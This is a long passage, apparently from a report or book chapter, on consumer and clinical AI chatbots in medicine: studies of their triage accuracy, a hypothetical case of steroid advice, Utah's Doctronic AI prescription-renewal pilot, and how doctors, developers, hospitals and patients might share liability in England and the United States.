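OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, which the chatbot uses to answer questions. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Under its general terms, users should not treat any output as a substitute for professional advice. But OpenAI also describes the product as helping to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", as Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). A person with chest pain could easily mistake such a recommendation for medical advice.

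Google's Fitbit health coach, which runs on Gemini models, reached its first American users in October 2025. Google describes it as a fitness trainer, sleep coach and health adviser in one. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) observe in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* that consumer platforms may call their output "informational" in the terms of service while presenting it in a confident, clinical tone.

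In England, a company cannot exclude liability in its terms for injury to a consumer caused by its negligence. A disclaimer may still help the company in court as evidence of what the user knew.

### Accurate models, inaccurate users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

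When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at naming conditions.

The exchange failed in two places. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because they lacked information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 of the users gave only partial information at first. Seven of them added more symptoms later, and nine never did.

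Second, participants left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

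These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness they had only read about, whereas someone with a real headache can say when it started. But Bean and colleagues found that a model's exam scores hardly predicted how well people did with it. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for the participants, because they were much better at using the chatbots. A developer who relied on either test would have been too optimistic about how well real people would do.

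### Newer tests of emergency advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers tested each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

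The figure attracted a lot of attention, but it comes from only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the error rate depends on how researchers ask the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same cases on six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of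 responses to the original prompt. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely.

All of those free answers told the patient to get care the same day, but the scoring scale had no category between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". Many also told the patient which signs would mean going to hospital at once. A patient who checked for those signs would be safer with this advice than the score suggests. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that the 51.6% figure is fragile, but they could not establish the right figure because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia and they could not test it.

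The most recent test is by Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT understated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. When asked again several days later, the models sometimes gave clinically different advice. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these models should not be used alone to decide whether a patient changes medication.

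Results vary with the kind of emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies. But they chose the right level of urgency in only 42% to 46% of all cases, mostly because they recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Irrelevant details can also change the response. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of the case, but in none after they added normal blood test results.

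### A visit about steroid tablets

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman has taken the steroid prednisolone for a year because of painful, stiff shoulders. She has gained weight and is always thirsty. She tells a chatbot everything except how long she has been on the drug. The chatbot replies that the steroid is probably the cause and that she should stop taking it and have her blood sugar checked.

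Most of this is good advice. Steroids can cause weight gain and diabetes, and people who have taken them for only a few days can usually just stop. After a year, though, her body may no longer make enough of the natural hormone the drug replaces, and she could collapse if she stops suddenly. Her doctor therefore disagrees with the chatbot about stopping.

The doctor should first ask whether the patient has already stopped, and then it helps to see the conversation. Xie and colleagues suggest asking why the patient is raising the advice and requesting a screenshot that shows the platform, the date and any data the chatbot used. Her question to the chatbot may be more useful than its answer, because it reveals the missing year at once. If she can't show the conversation, the doctor can treat the advice as something she has reported and check it against her record.

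The doctor then has to explain the disagreement. Xie and colleagues recommend steering the discussion towards the evidence, the risks and what the patient wants, and away from whether the AI or the doctor is cleverer. "It didn't know you had taken these for a year" is more persuasive than "Don't trust chatbots", and it lets the doctor admit that the chatbot was right about her weight. Doctors in the UK must in any case tell patients about the significant risks of a treatment decision, which here include collapsing.

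She still wants to come off the tablets, which is reasonable, so they agree to reduce the dose slowly and test her blood sugar that day. For advice this consequential, Xie and colleagues want the notes to include the chatbot's claim, the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it, any preference that affected the decision, and the final plan. The doctor could write, "Chatbot advised stopping prednisolone. Advised against sudden stop after a year's use, risk of collapse explained. Patient keen to stop because of weight. Reduce by 1 mg a month, glucose today." Writing this takes less than a minute. A chatbot's suggestion to walk more would need no separate note.

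Nobody has tested this procedure. Xie and colleagues themselves worry about the paperwork, and about doctors giving more attention to patients who bring a polished AI summary than to equally ill patients without one.

### If the visit goes wrong

Suppose the woman goes home, stops the tablets anyway and collapses. If the doctor explained the danger, she has little basis for a claim, because the doctor was not careless. Her claim is much stronger if the doctor only told her to ignore the chatbot.

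She could also try to sue the developer, but she would face all the difficulties that the man with the insulin injury faced. The developer would point out that she didn't say how long she had taken the drug. She could reply that anyone competent to advise on stopping a steroid would have asked. This is a strong reply, because the chatbot could have asked in one line.

Sometimes a patient or relative acts on a chatbot's advice before seeing a doctor. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Campos used several chatbots when his elderly father developed a severe rash and the first dermatology appointment was months away. The chatbots linked the rash to his father's kidney disease. Campos compared their answers, checked them online and emailed medical professionals about them, then changed his father's diet and skin care and applied a steroid cream. The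 rash had mostly cleared up by the appointment. One success doesn't show that this is safe, and few people would check so carefully. If the treatment had harmed his father, the dermatologist would have had no part in the decision to use it.

In another version of the steroid visit, the clinic is running late, the woman insists, and the doctor gives in and tells her to stop the tablets. The doctor has recommended something dangerous, when he or she could have respected the woman's right to refuse a drug by explaining the danger and offering a safer way to stop. Hardly any colleague would defend the advice under the Bolam test, and it makes no difference that a chatbot suggested it first. The woman is the hardest person to blame, because she asked her doctor about the chatbot's advice, as chatbot users are told to do.

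Or the doctor may be so irritated by the advice about the steroid that they dismiss the rest of the message too. Nobody tests the patient's blood sugar, and two weeks later she is in hospital with severe diabetes. Xie and colleagues warn that ignoring a clearly safety-relevant claim from an AI may increase a clinician's legal risk. In this case the source of the suggestion hardly matters, because a patient on long-term steroids who is always thirsty needs a blood sugar test whoever suggests it.

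The chatbot's warning could still influence a court. Mock jurors judged radiologists harshly for overruling a correct AI, though a doctor has better reasons to distrust an unfamiliar app than software the hospital chose. The woman also has a dated record of the conversation on her phone, so she holds the best evidence, which the hospital or the developer held in most of the earlier cases. But the record also shows what she forgot to mention.

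### When the patient is partly at fault

Even when a doctor or developer is liable, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 allows a court in England to reduce a careless patient's compensation by whatever share it considers fair. Suppose the doctor failed to warn the woman about stopping suddenly, but she had ignored a pharmacist's card that gave the same warning. If her losses were £80,000 and the court held her 25% responsible, she would receive £60,000.

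English courts rarely reduce a patient's compensation in this way, but the reduction can be large. In *Pidgeon v Doncaster Health Authority*, decided in 2001, a laboratory had wrongly reported a woman's cervical smear as normal. She missed later tests despite repeated reminders and developed cancer, and the court held her two-thirds responsible. Most American states also reduce compensation in proportion to the patient's fault. In a few others, including Alabama and Virginia, a patient who was even slightly at fault may receive nothing.

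It is disputed whether trusting a chatbot is careless. A defendant would argue that the patient had plenty of warning. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of advice on mental health treatment, found that 99.6% of replies to patients who asked about medication told them to consult a professional. People also seem to know that a chatbot is not a doctor. In experiments covered by *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, participants said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, though researchers rarely observed what people actually did. One participant in the study by Bean and colleagues withheld a detail to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right.

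A warning that appears in almost every reply doesn't help patients tell which replies are dangerous. Most people can't work this out for themselves, as the participants' poor choices among the chatbots' suggestions showed. A confident tone can also mislead people. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, two appeared to have thought of the AI as human-like, judging by remarks such as "the AI seemed pretty confident". Xie and colleagues think that patients may reasonably regard such personalised advice as authoritative. It also seems unreasonable for a company to blame customers for believing a product that it designed to sound like a doctor.

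It is probably fairest to judge a patient's responsibility by how specific the warning was. A woman who stops her tablets after her doctor has told her she could collapse has taken a risk she understood, but a woman who stops them after skipping past a "consult a professional" message she has seen many times has not.

### Accountability by control and role

Xie and colleagues propose allocating accountability "according to control and role". Developers and platforms would answer for the product's design, its data handling and the algorithm's behaviour. Hospitals and clinics would answer for their procedures, including how staff record AI advice and whom they alert when it looks dangerous. Clinicians would have to respond reasonably once a patient brings them advice that matters, but they would not answer for the workings of a system they did not develop or choose.

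Their example is a patient with chronic kidney disease whose chatbot recommends frequent use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. The doctor should check the patient's kidney function and other medicines, explain the risk, record the decision and offer a safer painkiller. If more patients arrive with the same advice, the clinic should report it to the company or to its own safety committee. Health systems would give patients guidance on warning signs, out-of-date information and how to save a conversation.

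In the steroid case, the developer would be responsible if the chatbot advised stopping without asking how long the patient had been taking the steroids, and the doctor would be responsible for everything after the patient showed him or her the advice. This is much fairer than holding the doctor responsible for both. Xie and colleagues add that checking the advice and recording the result should not transfer liability for the chatbot to the doctor.

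However, some of these duties are harder to enforce than others. A patient can complain about a doctor, but a doctor can't make OpenAI reveal which data lay behind an answer. Xie and colleagues accept that such disclosure is an aspiration for now and depends mainly on developers, institutions and regulators. In the meantime, the doctor's duty to check is the part of the proposal most likely to take effect. Shen and colleagues note that nobody has settled how far clinicians must go in reviewing or overriding what an AI tells a patient, so a doctor who accepts the duty can't be sure how much it requires.

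### The American exemption for professional software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
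- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that advises a doctor to reduce prednisolone slowly, and shows the guideline behind the advice, could qualify, but it would not if it gave that advice directly to the patient.

The FDA relaxed its policy on software for health professionals in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 guidance had favoured software that offered a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption still does not cover software for patients.

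Congress assumed that a professional can spot a bad recommendation and that a patient often can't. The experiment by Bean and colleagues supports the assumption about patients. The assumption about professionals has weaker support, since primary care doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed.

Software outside the exemption is a regulated device only if it also has a medical purpose, which depends largely on what the maker intends. OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore strengthens its case for staying outside device regulation, as well as its defence against an injured user. But the FDA can also consider how a company designs and promotes its product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use these chatbots for triage despite the disclaimer, and that regulators may need to require safety tests before release,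 as they do for medical devices.

A general chatbot also serves both patients and clinicians, and it usually has only the user's word for which they are. In the mental health audit, 99.6% of medication replies to patients recommended consulting a professional, compared with 57.7% of those to clinicians. A patient who begins a question with "I'm a doctor" may therefore get an answer with fewer warnings.

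## Doctronic in Utah: AI that renews prescriptions

The woman taking prednisolone was lucky to have an appointment where a doctor could correct the chatbot. Utah allows an AI to renew prescriptions for certain drugs, including prednisolone, and plans eventually to let it send renewals to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them.

American law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's "regulatory sandbox" lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. The first company to use it for prescribing was Doctronic, a startup that also runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up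 to 12 months.

Seven months after the January 2026 launch, Doctronic's physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### How a renewal works

The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, for which doctors normally order regular blood tests.

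Suppose a 68-year-old man in rural Utah takes the blood thinner apixaban for an irregular heartbeat. He proves his identity online and uploads a photo of the bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The AI then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, recent changes in his health, and lab tests he should have had.

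If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal. It passes the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complex, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The man can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to one of the company's physicians.

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

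| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would be far fewer than the agreement requires. Even with a full review in that phase, the man might take the tablets before anyone checked his case.

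### The rules Utah suspended

The state promised not to penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice or breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also promised not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on the renewals, so a prescription can carry a doctor's name even if no human has read it.

This second promise applies only if the doctor does nothing except serve as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. The state presumably wanted any doctor who treats a patient to meet the usual standards. But a named prescriber who became uneasy about the apixaban and phoned the man would lose protection that they would have kept by never looking at his case. The promise binds only the licensing authority, so the man could still sue the doctor.

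A less noticeable waiver may matter more to him. Telehealth providers in Utah must keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. The company says it logs every decision for review. Other laws may give the man access to that log, but he might have to sue to get it.

### What the first results show

Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". If the man has a bleed, he will go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed his prescription. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months after the launch, mentions no reports of serious safety incidents, but a bleed like this could go unreported.

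The state has published results for the first five months as percentages, without the number of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains what each percentage refers to. For every 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 720. The first physician agreed with 655 of these and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 65.
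- The AI referred 280 to a physician, who considered 193 of the referrals appropriate and 87 overcautious.

A second physician then reviewed only the disputed renewals. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%, but this procedure could not have lowered the rate. Both physicians relied on the information that the AI had gathered, much like the doctors who reviewed AMIE's interviews, so they may not have noticed if it failed to ask a relevant question. They also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

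As in the Boston study of AMIE, the sample is too small to rule out rare dangers. If 1 renewal in 500 were dangerous, the first 250 would have a 61% chance of including none.

The agreement with Doctronic calls for benchmarks but doesn't specify a pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98% in its first phase and above 99% in its second. Doctronic would miss both targets, even with the more generous figure for its agreement rate.

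Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because some of the AI's referrals were overcautious. The change would save patients time, but the first-phase results would no longer describe the system patients were using.

### Objections from doctors and security testers

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after its launch. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach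 ulcer.

The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still checked every renewal. This answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the third. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal that a physician doesn't review at the time, and argues that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raised a similar objection in comments to Fortune (2026), citing the need for judgement, context and accountability.

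Critics also want the AI to see the patient's full medical record. Surescripts might show that the man collected his apixaban every month but not that his kidneys were failing. The state considered requiring access to the record. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

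The memorandum's case is reasonable. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude the people who most need the service. Busy clinics often renew prescriptions without much checking, and missing medication is itself dangerous. If the man ran out of apixaban while waiting for an appointment, he could have a stroke, and probably nobody would call that an AI error. But according to the memorandum itself, past records are most useful in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's programme covers.

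It does propose stricter rules for some drugs. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a State of Utah presentation to the board confirms that one drug was removed from the list. Patients on apixaban would answer specific questions about bleeding, painkillers and planned operations before each renewal, and see a physician after about 90 days. Long-term users of prednisone, a close relative of prednisolone, would see a physician after 60 days and every three months after that.

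Outside security testers deliberately attacked the system, a method known as red teaming, and identified potential vulnerabilities. The state replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the software blocks controlled substances. That is a fair answer for the man with the irregular heartbeat, but it barely addresses the atypical user who lies to obtain a drug.

It is also unclear whether the programme complies with federal law, which Utah cannot waive. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen question its legality in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but the FDA oversees software that directly affects medical decisions. The company would not tell Perrone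 whether it had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose the man has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. He bought it without a prescription, so Surescripts has no record of it. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone on apixaban. The AI renews the apixaban for 90 days, and two weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

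In the first phase, a physician has approved the renewal, so a harmed patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against that physician. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) warns that when a clinician's approval is only nominal, the clinician bears the liability for the AI's actions. In the third phase, there may be no such physician, and the patient would have to consider claims against the other parties involved.

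**The company** is the obvious defendant because it wrote the questions and its software made the decision. The agreement preserves the man's legal remedies against the company. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. If it does, experts could testify that any careful doctor would have asked about ibuprofen. If a court instead treats the company as a software developer, it may argue that its testing was reasonable and its agreement rate high.

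A product liability claim may be easier in one respect, because the company has a weaker case for relying on the "learned intermediary" doctrine when no doctor comes between the software and the patient. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that this doctrine usually lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor.

**The named prescriber** made no decision about the man, so it would be hard to prove carelessness in his case. The man's lawyer could argue instead that it is careless to let thousands of prescriptions go out under one's name without reading them.

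**The original prescriber** may not know about the renewal, because the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to tell them. A patient who sued over the renewal would have a weak case against a prescriber who had no chance to object to it.

**The pharmacist** is the last professional who could stop the renewal, and may have sold the man the ibuprofen. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure and Doctronic's AI can't. The pharmacist's check is a useful safeguard, but it could make the pharmacist the new liability sink. The agreement requires Doctronic to label the renewal as AI-generated, but not to show the pharmacist what the man told the AI.

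**The patient** may share the blame if he gave a wrong answer. Under Utah's comparative fault law, he recovers nothing if he is at least half at fault, and each defendant pays only its own share. If his losses were $100,000 and a jury put 30% of the fault on him, 50% on the company and 20% on the pharmacist, the company would owe $50,000.

His share of the responsibility should depend on how the question was worded. Many people asked about "other medicines" wouldn't think of a painkiller from the supermarket. The questions proposed in the memorandum would mention anti-inflammatory painkillers and aspirin, so they should prevent more bleeds. However, a patient who still answered no would have a weaker claim.

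### The malpractice policy

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Harry Saag writes in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that the policy holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Its terms do not appear to be public, so patients can't tell how much it pays, what it excludes, or whether it covers renewals that no physician reviewed. The limit on total payouts matters because software repeats its mistakes. An AI that fails to ask about ibuprofen could harm dozens of patients before anyone notices, while a doctor who forgets to ask may harm one.

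Liability insurance also pays only what the insured company legally owes. In a May memorandum, the state found that Doctronic's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might refuse to enforce these terms, but an injured patient who read them might never call a lawyer. The state proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its presentation to the board lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the programme.

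Other insurance may not cover the gaps. In *Mind the AI 'stack gap', Tego CEO warns*, the head of a medical indemnity underwriter describes a hospital whose malpractice insurer refuses to pay because an AI made the decision, while the AI developer's technology policy excludes bodily injury. Medical Protection helps its members with problems involving AI only if a human still makes the decisions.

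In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said Utah is considering shared liability. Anderson sees Doctronic's insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept part of the risk. Until Utah adopts a specific rule, though, the man must rely on existing law.

### Whether removing the doctor helps the patient

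Removing the doctor makes it clearer who caused the error. Doctronic could not blame a physician for approving forty renewals in ten minutes. If its logs showed that the AI never asked any patient about ibuprofen, the company would also struggle to blame one careless employee. This is fairer than the first phase, in which a physician can be blamed for a gap in software that someone else designed.

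But the man may find it harder to get compensation from Doctronic than from a doctor. Courts have an established standard for judging doctors, who normally have insurance whose terms lawyers know. Against Doctronic, he might first have to establish which standard applies, then pay experts to examine the software. Even if he won, the startup or its undisclosed insurance policy might not be able to pay. Although his claim is clearer in principle, it is probably weaker in practice, at least until a court has decided a similar case.

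Utah can act without waiting for that case. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, state law allows these agreements to include restitution for users. The state could also require a company to accept the same standard of care as a physician, publish the limits and exclusions of its insurance, and give every patient a copy of the conversation. It will have many opportunities to set such terms. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion and two other companies, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

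## The American Medical Association's plan for dividing liability

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest physicians' group, wants laws that would cover every company, whereas Utah negotiates liability terms with one company at a time. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the issue brief the AMA published on 29 October 2026, which sets out who should be responsible for decisions, actions and failures involving AI. About two weeks later, the AMA issued a policy calling for federal and state legislation.

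Most American physicians now have a stake in how liability is divided. In *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?*, Pennic (2026) reports an AMA survey in which 81% of physicians used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023.

### What the AMA wants from each party

The brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the health systems that deploy AI. Its principle, according to Tanner, is that accountability should rest with the party best able to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. The AMA does not want physicians to bear all the responsibility because much of the development and deployment of AI is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

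In the insulin example, the developer knows whose data trained the tool, the hospital decides how long appointments last, and the doctor can ask the patient how he eats. The principle would make each of them liable for the errors they could have prevented. Madeira and colleagues proposed almost the same division for Europe. AMA representative Jesse Ehrenfeld had already said in an interview with TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

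The November policy, as Bettelheim reports it, is more specific. The last column of this table includes some inference about how the demands would work together.

| Party | What the AMA wants | When the party would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Legal protection when using a tool as intended | After misusing a tool or making a separate mistake |
| Developer | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of the product's limitations and performance data | When the product injures a patient despite proper use |
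| Hospital, health system, insurer or vendor that requires a tool | Responsibility for the requirement | When the required use leads to a harmful error |

The developer largely decides what counts as using a tool "as intended." If the instructions for the insulin tool tell doctors to verify every recommendation independently, the developer can argue that any doctor who missed an error wasn't using the tool as intended. American developers already have a reason to write such instructions, because the FDA's exemption for professional software covers only tools that let professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves.

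Legislators could write their own definition and protect any doctor whose reliance on the tool was reasonable. But a doctor who acted reasonably already has a good defence to a negligence claim, so the main benefit might be getting out of the lawsuit sooner.

The AMA has in mind cases where an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from, for example, incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check the inputs. "Unable" could cover both a doctor whose hospital never received the missing result and one who could have found it by opening another tab, though the first deserves more protection.

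A startup can owe patients more than it can pay, a problem that Doctronic's patients may face. Compulsory insurance addresses that problem, but it doesn't make the startup more likely to be liable. It could still improve safety, because an insurer that charges more to cover a poorly tested tool gives the developer a reason to test it.

Disclosure would help doctors decide when to trust a tool and help patients prove a defect. The AMA notes that federal regulators already require developers of electronic health records to give users certain information about the AI in them. But disclosure can move blame back to the doctor. If a developer mentions on page 40 of a technical document that its tool is less accurate in people over 80, it can argue that it warned the doctors who used it.

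Holding institutions responsible for AI tools is easier to justify when they require doctors to use them, because a doctor who isn't allowed to switch a tool off can't avoid its risks. The AMA had already called for clearly aligned liability where AI use is mandatory, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. But a hospital could make the tool optional and still schedule appointments too short for doctors to manage without it.

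### Contracts that return the cost to the user

Holding developers liable achieves little if their customers have agreed to pay them back. The brief therefore targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

Suppose a hospital's licence for an AI tool requires it to indemnify the developer for any claim arising from clinical use. A jury orders the developer to pay a patient $800,000. The developer pays, then bills the hospital for the same amount. The patient has the money, but the developer has lost nothing and has less reason to fix the tool. A large hospital might refuse these terms, but a two-doctor practice will probably accept them.

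Some indemnities are fair, such as one that protects the developer when a hospital connects the tool to the wrong laboratory feed. A ban would make more sense if it covered only losses caused by defects in the developer's product. It should also address clauses that leave final decisions to doctors, since such a clause protected the developer in the Alabama heart-screening case.

### A hidden defect and a missed preference

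Suppose the man who fell after starting insulin lives in the United States, and the flaw in the tool's training data caused his fall. His losses are $400,000, and his doctor used the tool as intended. Under the AMA's plan, the doctor would pay nothing. The developer's insurer should pay the full amount, and could not use an indemnity clause to recover it from the hospital. If the hospital required doctors to use the tool, the man could also claim against the hospital.

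The man would lose his claim against the doctor and still face most of the old difficulties in suing the developer. The performance data would help him, but the demands that Bettelheim reports include no equivalent of the EU's presumptions of defect.

A state law against malpractice claims might not completely protect the doctor either, because it would not remove federal duties. According to the AMA, a federal rule on discrimination in health care requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA had opposed an earlier version of the rule, and in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, it objected that the final version still put new duties on physicians and exposed them to penalties.

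The second error concerns the woman with cancer who wants above all to stay independent. Her doctor follows the AI's ranking, which is based on survival alone, and recommends the intensive treatment without asking what matters to her. She spends many of her remaining months needing daily help.

The AI's survival figures were correct, so the developer may not be liable for a defect. The AMA's principle suggests that the doctor should be liable, because the doctor was best placed to ask about the patient's wishes. The doctor's malpractice insurer would then pay any compensation. The doctor might reply that they used the tool as intended, to rank treatments. A well-drafted law would protect the doctor from liability for errors in the tool, but not for failing to ask the patient what she wanted. The developer would deserve some of the blame if it had concealed that the ranking considered only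 survival, as would the hospital if it had switched off a screen for asking patients about their goals.

In practice, probably nobody would pay. When a patient claims she was not properly informed, American courts generally ask whether a reasonable patient would have refused the treatment with proper information. Many reasonable patients would accept the intensive treatment for six more months of life. Her claim is weak because her preference was personal, which is also why the doctor needed to ask about it.

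### The patient's part

The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients, but patients are not among the three parties to which it assigns responsibility. This is partly good for them, because it gives them no duty to catch an AI's mistakes. However, the reported demands also give them no right to see an AI's output, correct it or ask for a decision made without AI.

These demands also don't distinguish one-way from dialogue designs. The questions of whether a doctor used a tool as intended and whether anyone required its use apply equally to a recommendation sent only to the doctor and to a report that doctor and patient discuss. The underlying principle, however, has different results in the two cases. A patient who never sees the output can't prevent an error, but one who is talking to the AI may be the person best placed to correct a wrong medical history. A developer could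 then use the AMA's principle to blame a patient who forgot to mention an operation. Legislators could prevent this by specifying that the chance to correct a mistake doesn't by itself create a duty to do so.

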